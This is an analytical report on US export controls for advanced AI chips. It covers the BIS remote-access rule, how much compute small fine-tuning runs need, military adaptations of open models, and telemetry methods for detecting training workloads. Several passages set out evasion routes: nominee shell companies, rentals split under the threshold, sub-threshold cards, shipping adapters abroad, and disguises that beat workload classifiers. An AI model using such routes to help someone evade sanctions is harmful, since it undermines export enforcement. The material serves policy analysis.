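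According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned suppliers in May 2025 to be wary of cloud companies that trained AI models for businesses headquartered in China, since the work might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning was a "red flag", which obliges a seller to make enquiries but does not forbid the sale.

Nvidia's accounts show that the billing address for a chip order can be far from the company behind it. Nvidia used to report sales by billing location, but in November 2025 it switched to the customer's headquarters. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that the change revealed another $7.9 billion of 2024 sales to companies headquartered in China. Those sales were not necessarily unlawful, and they may include less powerful products that Nvidia can sell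 to Chinese companies without a licence.

### Megaspeed and the Chinese-owned suppliers

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-known case. The US Justice Department is investigating whether it evaded export controls by obtaining chips for use by China, and the US government blacklisted it in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither the investigation nor the blacklisting is a court verdict.

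Location checks could help settle whether any of Megaspeed's chips went missing, but they can't show whether it rented computing power to Chinese companies, which is the other concern. CBS News cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed and another company operating in Malaysia, Aolani, provided cloud AI services to Alibaba and ByteDance.

CBS News also looked at American companies with Chinese owners. Aivres, a California company that builds servers, was called Inspur until the US government blacklisted companies in its Chinese parent's group in March 2023. Aivres itself is not blacklisted. The New York Times found that it exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Megaspeed and Aolani received Aivres servers.

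The other company, RiCloud AI, runs data centres from San Jose, and its parent is based in Shenzhen. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky, in a $120 million deal. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing, and Aivres did not respond to CBS News's questions.

A registry would have listed a California company as the first owner of these servers, and a timed check could have confirmed where they went next. The link to China was through the companies' ownership, which reporters and analysts found in corporate filings.

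### What the November rule requires

BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule as a restriction on supplying chips to overseas data centres that "remotely supply significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargo list also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

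A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than the threshold amount of computing power to such companies. The customer's ultimate parent counts, so the rule applies even when the customer is a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. It still applies if the customer rents through a go-between. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers in other countries that train or supply models for Chinese companies.

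Export rules already covered a "transfer (in-country)", which normally means handing goods to someone else within the same foreign country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now also treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer of this kind. A data centre in Japan that lawfully bought chips for Japanese customers would therefore need a licence before renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. A location check can't detect this kind of transfer because the chips stay where they are.

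Data centres that already supply Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The system must only make recommendations and must not generate new content. Checking that a customer qualifies would require knowing what the chips were computing, so the exemption depends heavily on what the customer says.

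The National Law Review article points out that the rule's text covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would trigger the licence requirement, but the same rental in Virginia would not, although other restrictions, such as those on weapons work, could still apply.

### Would a few rented chips count?

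The threshold is an "aggregate TPP" of 12 million. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance, the speed score BIS uses to decide which chips need an export licence. The rule's summary uses the word "significant", but the binding test is the number. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats the word and the number as equivalent. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not separately define "significant" for the 90-day deadline, but thinks BIS probably means the same threshold.

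An H100 scores 15,832, and a newer B300 scores about 54,000. The table shows what these scores mean for rentals by a Chinese-owned company at a data centre outside the United States.

| Chips rented | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 127,000 | 1% |
| 8 B300s (one server) | 432,000 | 4% |
| 100 H100s | 1.6 million | 13% |
| 757 H100s | 11.98 million | just under 100% |
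| 2,400 B300s (300 servers) | 130 million | about 1,080% |

The last row assumes eight chips per server and matches the size of RiCloud's lease, though the rule would apply to such a lease only if the computing power went to or for a company headquartered in an embargoed country. A single server falls far below the threshold. The largest H100 rental that the rule doesn't cover, 757 chips, could still do up to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

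The threshold depends on the number of chips and their speed, but not on how long they are used. A company could use its 757 H100s for a year without crossing it, and would do far more computing than one that rented 800 for a day.

Several small rentals might still exceed the limit combined. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre, which suggests adding their access together. If so, 95 Chinese companies renting one eight-chip H100 server each would take the data centre over the limit. Katten describes the threshold as counting computing supplied to "a" company, which would leave each of the 95 below it. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could settle the question then.

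The rule may not count rentals from separate providers together. It combines "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads, even if the link is only digital. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers would stay below the threshold at both, and neither provider would have an obvious way to find out about the other rental.

An older control, from 2023, could also affect small data centres. BIS says the control already requires a licence when a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that the company uses more than half of the computing power. WilmerHale's account of this test mentions no minimum size. If there is none, a site with 16 chips could need a licence because it rented nine to one Chinese company, while a cloud company with 10,000 chips could rent the same company nine chips without a licence.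 BIS maintains that the control has always covered remote users, and it expects companies that have broken the control to report themselves. National Law Review expects this reading to surprise many companies in China and South-East Asia.

Location data can help a regulator rule out some breaches. A cloud company with only 500 H100s can't supply more than 7.9 million TPP, whoever its customers are, unless its data centre is linked to another. This lets BIS focus on larger sites, where it would need records of how much computing each customer used.

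### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of the November rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers, and for years BIS told cloud companies that their services were none of these. BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which implies that it thought it needed more authority.

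Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access directly, license it and penalise violations. Senators from both parties are behind the companion bill. The House bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

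The bill would mainly make rules like the November one harder to challenge in court. It could also give BIS a basis for regulating rentals inside the United States, because it treats access as separate from export. Neither change would make it easier to identify the customer. A cloud company would still have to do that, and BIS would still depend on what the company found.

### What customer checks verify

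Banks have long had to confirm who their customers are before opening an account, a practice called know-your-customer, or KYC. For AI chips, a KYC check tries to establish whether the customer is a real organisation, who owns and controls it, and whether it or its owners are on a list of restricted parties. This mostly involves comparing documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for links to companies on the Entity List, the main US blacklist for exports.

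The November rule also requires a company selling chips to a data centre to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before the sale, so sellers no longer benefit from not asking.

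BIS has applied a similar idea to chips it allows into China. A Chinese importer must vet its customers to prevent blacklisted organisations and those tied to foreign militaries from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

Shell companies are the obvious weakness. The Shenzhen company could pay an agent to set up a business in Singapore, with a local director and a local shareholder who has privately agreed to follow the Shenzhen company's instructions. The provider would see genuine registration papers, a real passport and a Singaporean owner. The private agreement, which shows who is in control, would not appear in any public register. A rental above the threshold would still need a licence, because the rule covers indirect control. But the requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so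 a supplier that was deceived despite making reasonable enquiries may not have broken the rule.

The same trick could defeat the threshold. Ten shell companies could each rent 100 H100s at one data centre, and the provider would have no reason to combine their totals unless it discovered they had the same owner.

Some ownership structures are easier to uncover. In the CBS News investigation of RiCloud and Aivres, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates sanctions evasion, found the Chinese parents in corporate filings. A competent check would have found them too. It is less clear what the supplier should do then, because a sale within the United States is not an export, even if the buyer's parent is in Shenzhen.

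Customers also change after they pass a KYC check. The whisky company that leased RiCloud's servers, Agencia Comercial Spirits, made $609,000 in net income in 2025. It has since committed to data-centre deals worth $488 million to $598 million, after appointing the chairman of RiCloud's parent as its own. The company says it was reviewing opportunities outside its core business. A check in early 2025 would have found a small drinks importer. Avellar and Grunewald say that KYC works as a screen before export but not as continuing monitoring, and they rate its effectiveness as medium.

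The November rule partly addresses this by making the data centre responsible for later changes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that sellers must tell buyers about this duty when they supply chips without a licence. The duty would work best with repeated checks, since an operator can't report a change of ownership that it hasn't noticed.

Even an accurate, up-to-date customer check shows only who the customer is. A Singaporean contractor with Singaporean owners and no link to an embargoed country would pass whether it rented a server to sort holiday photographs or to train a model to find air-defence radars.

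## Would location checks hinder a small fine-tuning run inside a permitted country?

Location checks would hardly hinder such a run. Fine-tuning a large language model on a billion tokens of specialised text (a token is a word or part of a word) takes about two days on one eight-chip server, which can answer every location check while it works. A location rule would hinder the run only if someone had taken the chips to a forbidden country, and even then the run could finish before anybody noticed. The rule does more to hinder very large projects, and it may help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't stop anyone who has the fine-tuned model from sending the file anywhere.

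### How much computing the run needs

Suppose an engineering company wants a language model with 70 billion parameters to answer questions about its technical manuals, which contain a billion tokens, or several thousand books' worth of text. Developers estimate the computing with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. For the company's model:

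6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Eight H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed do 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the job takes about 150,000 seconds, or 42 hours.

Memory is a tighter limit than speed. The model's parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the eight chips have 640 gigabytes in total. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and for each one it also has to store the latest correction and two running averages. These are often stored at 32 bits each, which brings the total to almost 1,000 gigabytes, too much for one server without workarounds.

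Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small set of added ones. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an American AI company, gives the formula:

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the model's original parameter tables. B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A, so it needs little more memory than running the finished model.

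LoRA also needs less computation. If W has N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-and-add steps per token, while LoRA takes 2N² + 6NR, where R is the width of the thin tables. With N at 8,192 and R at 16, LoRA takes 67 per cent as many steps. If the chips reach 35 per cent of their peak, the company's job would take about 28 hours with LoRA, rather than 42.

The saving needn't produce a worse model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when a dataset held more information than the added parameters could store. It estimates that a token carries about one bit of information and a parameter can store about two. An adapter (the set of added parameters) with 500 million parameters could therefore store the information in all billion tokens, at less than 1 per cent of the size of the original model.

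The size of the job changes in proportion to the model and the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Time on eight H100s at 35% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 100 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | about half an hour |
| 70 billion | 100 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 hours |
| 70 billion | 1 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 42 hours |
| 70 billion | 10 billion | 4 × 10²¹ | 17 days |

The company's run would use about 1/185,000 of the computing that a site with 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days. If the site's average utilisation rose by one percentage point, the extra computing would be enough for about 1,850 such runs, so nobody could find one from the site's totals.

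### How published runs compare

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that the chips reach 35 per cent of their peak, and two recent papers give enough detail to test it. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, adapted Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer questions about defence. Their first stage processed about 117 million tokens in roughly two hours on two Nvidia B200 chips. By the rule of thumb, that took 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 17 per cent of what the chips could have done at their peak in that time. At that rate the company's run would take 86 hours, or about three and a half days.

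*Train the Trainers* (2026) describes a much smaller job, a LoRA run for a system that supports soldiers' mental health on the battlefield. It took 494 seconds on one A100, Nvidia's previous generation of chip, and used 5.65 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 37 per cent of what the chip could do in that time at peak speed. That FLOP count is probably an estimate from a similar formula, and if it ignores the computation that LoRA saves, the true share was nearer a quarter. So 35 per cent looks slightly optimistic, but a run that took twice as long would still finish within a working week.

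Civilian research projects also fine-tune models on small amounts of hardware. *Domaino1s* (2025) covers models that explain their answers in high-stakes fields, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports about 10,000 short experiments. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) includes a model the same size as the company's.

| Project | Parameters | Chips | Time per run |
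|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 8 billion | 2 or 3 B200s | 166 chip-hours over four stages |
| *Domaino1s* | 7 billion | 4 RTX 6000 Ada workstation cards | about 48 chip-hours |
| *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* | 4 to 8 billion | 1 A100, H100 or H200 | just under an hour, including tests |
| *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* | up to 70 billion | 8 A100s for the largest model | 3 chip-hours on average |

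The company's run would take 333 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The published runs needed fewer because they used smaller models, less data or both. The average of 3 chip-hours covers models of several sizes, so it doesn't show how long the largest took, but the runs behind it confirm that eight chips older than the H100 can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model.

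A fine-tuning project usually takes more than one run. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to find good settings for a military model. Forty runs the size of the company's would keep one server busy for about 70 days. Preparing the data takes computing too. Park and colleagues used other language models to write 255,000 training questions and answers, and their figure of 166 chip-hours covers only the training. Even so, the 40 runs would use about 0.02 per cent of the 10,000-chip site's ceiling.

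### Military versions of open models

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, or parameters. Researchers in several countries have adapted these open models for military work.

The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) described for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Six researchers built it from Llama 2 13B, a model released by the American company Meta. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could gather intelligence and help with operational decisions.

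Reuters could not confirm how much computing power ChatBIT used. If each record held 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would have taken about six hours on a single H100. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the dataset "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what it could achieve. Her doubt about the results is reasonable, since the researchers didn't explain how they measured performance. But she was comparing the dataset with the trillions of tokens used to train a model from scratch, and Meta had already done that training.

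Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Meta had few means of enforcing the terms on a model anyone could download. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, also described using Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

In the United States, FitzGerald and colleagues at the company EdgeRunner AI further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the resulting model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on four military tests at three settings each. EdgeRunner's model did better in three of the twelve comparisons and worse in two, with no statistically significant difference in the other seven.

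Those seven ties are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the tests were short. On a cyber operations test with 142 questions, EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, and the result still counted as a tie. EdgeRunner also wrote the tests and keeps them secret on national-security grounds. The project probably used more than one server, since its training system could spread a run over several.

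Park and colleagues, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, trained Alibaba's model on public US military documents and defence news. On their own multiple-choice test, the model's score rose from 78.5 per cent after the first stage of training to 86 per cent after the last. They list two other military models from 2024: TRACLM, trained on doctrine, and MilChat, trained on data about equipment.

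These cases show that developers can adapt a civilian model for military work with modest amounts of data, and that the starting model can come from a rival country. Chinese researchers used an American model, and South Koreans working with a defence company used a Chinese one. The cases don't show that small runs can produce dangerous weapons. The South Korean and American models mostly answer questions about doctrine, procedures and field medicine, and nothing suggests that the work was unlawful.

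### Five places to do the run

If the 42-hour run has a prohibited purpose, whether a location rule makes any difference depends on whose chips it uses and where they are.

A laboratory in Singapore could do a small fine-tuning run on eight H100s that it owns and has registered. It would comply with every location rule, and the chips would pass every check. The run might breach Singaporean law or the end-use terms of the export licence, but the chips' location would not reveal that.

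A foreign tenant could rent the same eight chips for two days, and the location checks would give the same results. Even if the tenant were Chinese, a rental this small would fall far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

If a dealer instead moves the eight chips to Shenzhen, they can no longer pass a timed check for Singapore. Location checks are meant to detect this kind of diversion. But a 42-hour run fits easily between two weekly checks, and an inspector who sampled 300 chips at a site of 10,000 would probably not notice one missing server. Even if the regulator found out, the Chip Security Act would not give it a way to switch the chips off.

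Stopping one dealer wouldn't stop the run either. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. If location checks had prevented 99 per cent of that smuggling, the remaining 6,600 would still have filled 825 eight-chip servers, each able to do about 50 such runs in 90 days. The same cut would severely hinder a company trying to train a foundation model on 100,000 chips.

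The developer could also avoid covered chips. A gaming card that scores just under BIS's limit of 4,800 is about 30 per cent as fast as an H100, so eight of them would need about six days if they ran as efficiently as H100s. They probably wouldn't, because gaming cards have less memory and slower connections between them. Storing the model at 4 bits per parameter would ease the memory problem by shrinking it from 140 gigabytes to 35.

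*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes LoRA runs that used 4-bit storage on a single L20, a 48-gigabyte chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after the US tightened its export controls in 2023. The whole project took 400 to 500 chip-hours. Its datasets were tiny, and fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take one L20 several months. But chips below the export-control threshold are already good enough for fine-tuning smaller models.

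Small fine-tuning runs become more useful every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The estimate is for training from scratch, but the improvement also helps small runs, because the open models that developers start from become more capable for their size.

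The run could take place inside the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not require location checks. Even if the Act did require them, the chips would pass. The work might still be illegal, but investigators would have to learn about it in some other way.

### Is computing the hard part?

Some of the most worrying uses may need little computing, so Avellar and Grunewald conclude that checks on how people use chips should be one layer of a broader strategy, not the main protection against the most determined adversaries. Their conclusion applies even more strongly to location checks, which don't address use at all.

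A project that needs little compute can still be difficult. The 42-hour estimate assumes that the developer already has suitable data and a capable starting model, and it doesn't measure how good the result would be. Judging that takes expertise, which may be harder to find than a server. FitzGerald and colleagues had three Army officers with more than 45 years' combined experience check most of their test questions.

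How much location matters also depends on which stage of development creates the danger. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a dangerous ability can come only from an expensive training run, regulators can watch the relatively few sites capable of one. Knowing where the chips are then helps a great deal. If existing models need only a little fine-tuning to become dangerous, regulators would have to watch far more hardware. If people can already download a dangerous model, even running it becomes a concern, and small models can run on a laptop.

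Whoever has the most chips can usually train the most capable models, so location checks may help preserve a lead even as older abilities spread. That is a good reason to have the checks if the worry is who has the best model, but it is less reassuring when an ordinary model may be good enough once adapted.

### What location checks still contribute

Defenders of location checks can accept all this and reply that the checks constrain small runs indirectly, for example by making chips more expensive in barred countries. A smuggler who risks exposure will charge more. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if people can evade it, as long as evasion costs more.

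Location checks would have only a slight effect on a small run. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $400,000, about the price per server in RiCloud's lease, and lasts five years. A 42-hour run uses about a thousandth of the server's life, worth about $400. If smuggling controls doubled the price of servers, the run would cost about $400 more, while a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion more. A military laboratory that used its server all year would barely notice the increase, though someone who had to buy a whole server for a single run would.

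Location records are more useful to investigators who already suspect something. Suppose an informant says that a cloud company in Johor rented out eight H100s for a prohibited run last month. The regulator could use a registry to find out which companies there have H100s and ask them for billing records, when it might not otherwise know whom to ask. The possibility of such an inquiry could deter cloud companies, which have a business to lose.

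This still depends on having an informant, though. The public learned of ChatBIT and the other military models described above because their developers wrote papers about them, and a developer with something to hide wouldn't publish them. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and a registry would make it easier to follow up on the information they produce.

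The best argument that location checks are an indirect constraint is that they could limit use of the finished model. Running a model for many people takes far more computing than adapting it. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate the computing needed to monitor a stream of events continuously, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,500 every minute. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one H100 at 35 per cent of its peak could handle about 13 such streams. A military that wanted to monitor 100,000 streams would need about 7,700 H100s, and probably more, because chips generating text often run less efficiently than this estimate assumes. Location checks could make it harder to assemble so many in a barred country.

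Lighter use needs much less computing power. In another scenario, each person asks 25 questions a day, and each question involves about 13,500 tokens, including the earlier conversation. On the same assumptions, the eight H100s that did the fine-tuning could serve about 1,700 people during an eight-hour day.

Smaller models may not need data-centre chips. FitzGerald and colleagues chose a small model partly so that soldiers could use it without a network. They measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, faster than most people read. So location checks limit a barred country's use of a large model on a national scale, but they would barely affect serving a model to a few hundred analysts or running one on a laptop.

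### Weights cross borders

A developer can also fine-tune a model in one country and use it in another. If the company's adapter has 500 million parameters stored at 16 bits each, it takes up about 1 gigabyte, which someone could download in 80 seconds at 100 megabits a second. The adapter works only with the original model, but the recipient can download that separately if it is open. Downloading the complete 140-gigabyte model would take about three hours at that speed.

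The Singapore laboratory could therefore do the run on chips that pass every location check and send the adapter to Shenzhen. The recipient could use it on Huawei chips, gaming cards, or a few servers smuggled in years before. Sending the adapter might be illegal, but the chips in Singapore would not have moved, and those in Shenzhen might never have been under a location rule.

Regulators could also try to control where model weights go. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a small number of secure data centres, where inspectors could monitor how people used the model. They warn that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop. Restricting weights in this way would also come too late for Llama 2, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, because people around the world have already downloaded them.

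## What would have to be added to see the workload?

A regulator would need to examine the training data and find out what the finished model is for. Checks on declared use can show that a customer's story is plausible, billing records can show how much computing the customer used, and power draw can show that a chip was training a model. These checks would not reliably distinguish a fine-tuning run on military documents from the same run on customer-service transcripts. Protected hardware that records which data a program reads could eventually do so, but someone would still have to judge the data, and much of the technology is unfinished.

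### Two runs with the same arithmetic

Suppose two customers rent identical eight-chip servers in Singapore. Each fine-tunes the same open 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, which keeps a server busy for about 42 hours. One customer uses military documents and the other uses transcripts of customer-service calls.

The training program turns each token into a number, cuts the text into pieces of equal length and feeds them to the chips in batches. The amount of work per token depends on the size of the model, so "missile" and "refund" require the same multiplications in the same order. That is why the formula for the size of a run, 6 × parameters × tokens, has no term for the subject of the text. The two servers use the same memory, draw about the same power and finish at about the same time. They differ in the text and the reason for training on it.

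Five kinds of check look at use rather than place. They differ in how close they get to the text.

| Method | What the checker examines | Who must co-operate | Could it tell the two runs apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | A declaration and company records | The seller or cloud provider, and the customer | Only if the declaration looks wrong |
| Auditing computing supplied | Billing and allocation records | The cloud provider | No |
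| Inferring the type of job | Power draw, utilisation, network traffic | The cloud provider or chip owner | No |
| Attesting software and data | A signed record of what the chip ran | The chip maker, the owner and the customer | Yes, if somebody also judges the data |
| Adding a secure processor | The chip's memory or connections | The chip maker, the owner and usually a government | Yes, if it can read the data and has a rule for judging it |

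### Comparing declared use with the customer's business

For the least intrusive check, Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers fill in a form declaring their line of business and what they plan to run and where, and acknowledging the prohibited uses. An accredited auditor would compare the answers with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements, then report to BIS. The auditor would see the declaration but none of the customer's data.

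Exporters could start soon because the work resembles the customer checks they already do, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low. Their example of a warning sign is a biological research laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing. A two-day rental of one server, however, would look normal for almost any company.

The check might catch a customer whose declared work doesn't fit its business, such as a whisky importer that says it is designing radar. It is less useful for a software consultancy, which could plausibly do either of the Singapore jobs. If the consultancy declares customer-service work, its registry filings will be the same whether or not the declaration is true. An honest defence contractor that declared work on military documents would attract attention even if the work was lawful.

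### Auditing the computing each customer gets

A compute provisioning audit adds up how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records, work out each customer's FLOP and check the total against the chip-hours it billed. If it had not measured utilisation, it could assume a typical figure or estimate one from power draw. It would report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

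Nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls, though cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as medium for effectiveness and relatively invasive. It would show outsiders how much computing each customer bought, and a competitor could learn a lot from that. Avellar and Grunewald also want providers to share information, as banks do about suspected fraud, because one provider may see only part of a customer's use.

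An audit would probably not cover the two Singapore customers, because Avellar and Grunewald would limit audits to customers above a threshold. If it did cover them, it would record the same usage for both, about 333 chip-hours and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP each.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. One customer who rents a single H100 for a fortnight uses 336 chip-hours, slightly more than the whole conversion run. A threshold low enough to include that run would therefore also include students, start-ups and many ordinary businesses, without revealing what any of them was doing. At the other extreme, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 240,000 times the size of the Singapore runs.

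The audits are better suited to rules about quantity. For example, they could help BIS enforce its November 2026 limit on computing supplied to Chinese-headquartered companies, although that limit applies to capacity and an audit measures work done.

### Inferring the type of job

Training has a physical signature because, unlike answering queries, it includes a backward pass through the model and an update of the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the energy used in training at three times that used in answering queries for the same number of tokens. They argue that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

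Their classifier, a program that sorts recordings into types, uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the cable that powers a chip, so that they did not have to trust the chip's own readings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of probe to test whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) moved the measurement further from the chip by simulating the power supply of a whole data centre.

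| Experiment | Test conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, with up to eight chips in a server; readings once a second | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI jobs | 97% accuracy in sorting training, answering queries and non-AI work |
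| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 running one small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained undeclared training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre with one dominant job | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with 1% false alarms |

These are strong results, and Kimpson's figure includes training that he disguised in five ways. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 per cent covers only undisguised jobs, but they tested four disguises separately. Their classifier caught at least 99 per cent of jobs under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a second test raised that last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for their hardest cases, although they caught at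 least 99.6 per cent of disguised runs that used several chips.

Such a classifier would therefore probably recognise both of the Singapore jobs as training, with nothing to distinguish them. Rahman and Tajdari's tests included 42 LoRA fine-tuning runs, all of which their classifier was meant to label "training", whatever the data.

Error rates also matter more at a large site than in an experiment. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are training models. At Rahman and Tajdari's published rates, one reading of each chip would correctly flag about 99 of them, but would also flag about 300 of the others. Repeated readings would clear some of the false alarms, but the correct flags would still include any chips that customers were lawfully using to fine-tune chatbots.

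Kimpson's approach looks more promising because it compares a chip's activity with the job its operator has declared. The checker records the chip's current during permitted work, and the monitor raises an alarm if later activity looks different. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 bursts of undeclared training, typically within three seconds. If a Singapore customer declared that its server would only answer queries, fine-tuning on that server should set off the alarm. But if the customer had declared a fine-tuning run on service transcripts, the recording would also be of fine-tuning. Kimpson did not test two runs that differed only in their data, and there is little reason to expect his monitor to tell them apart.

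His results also depend on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording sometimes caused constant false alarms, which at least alerted the checker to a problem. In other tests, a faulty recording made the monitor miss training with no sign of trouble. The model he used had 168 million parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as the model in the Singapore example.

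Small runs are harder to see further from the chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which does not by itself identify it as an AI data centre. One eight-chip server would draw less than a thousandth of that. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the rhythm of one training run that used 90 per cent of the computing jobs' peak power. Their simulation ran four fine-tuning runs in the background whether or not the big run was present, so the detector had to ignore these small runs as part of the noise.

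Network traffic reveals little about the workload either. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network. In the Singapore example, it would stay inside one server. An outside observer might notice each customer uploading its dataset, roughly 4 gigabytes of text, but both uploads would be the same size and would normally be encrypted.

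Who has to co-operate depends on whom the checker distrusts. A cloud company can read its chips' counters without opening a tenant's files. A regulator checking the cloud company needs readings that the company can't alter, and Rahman and Tajdari say this would require tamper-resistant hardware, signed messages and protected monitoring software. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects several of the same readings, but less often and under the cloud company's control. An outside probe doesn't rely on the operator's honesty in the same way, but it needs physical access to the server, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it would also need continuous monitoring on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores using a chip's timing and memory behaviour to estimate how busy it is, without trusting its firmware. That estimate would be even less specific than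 knowing the type of job.

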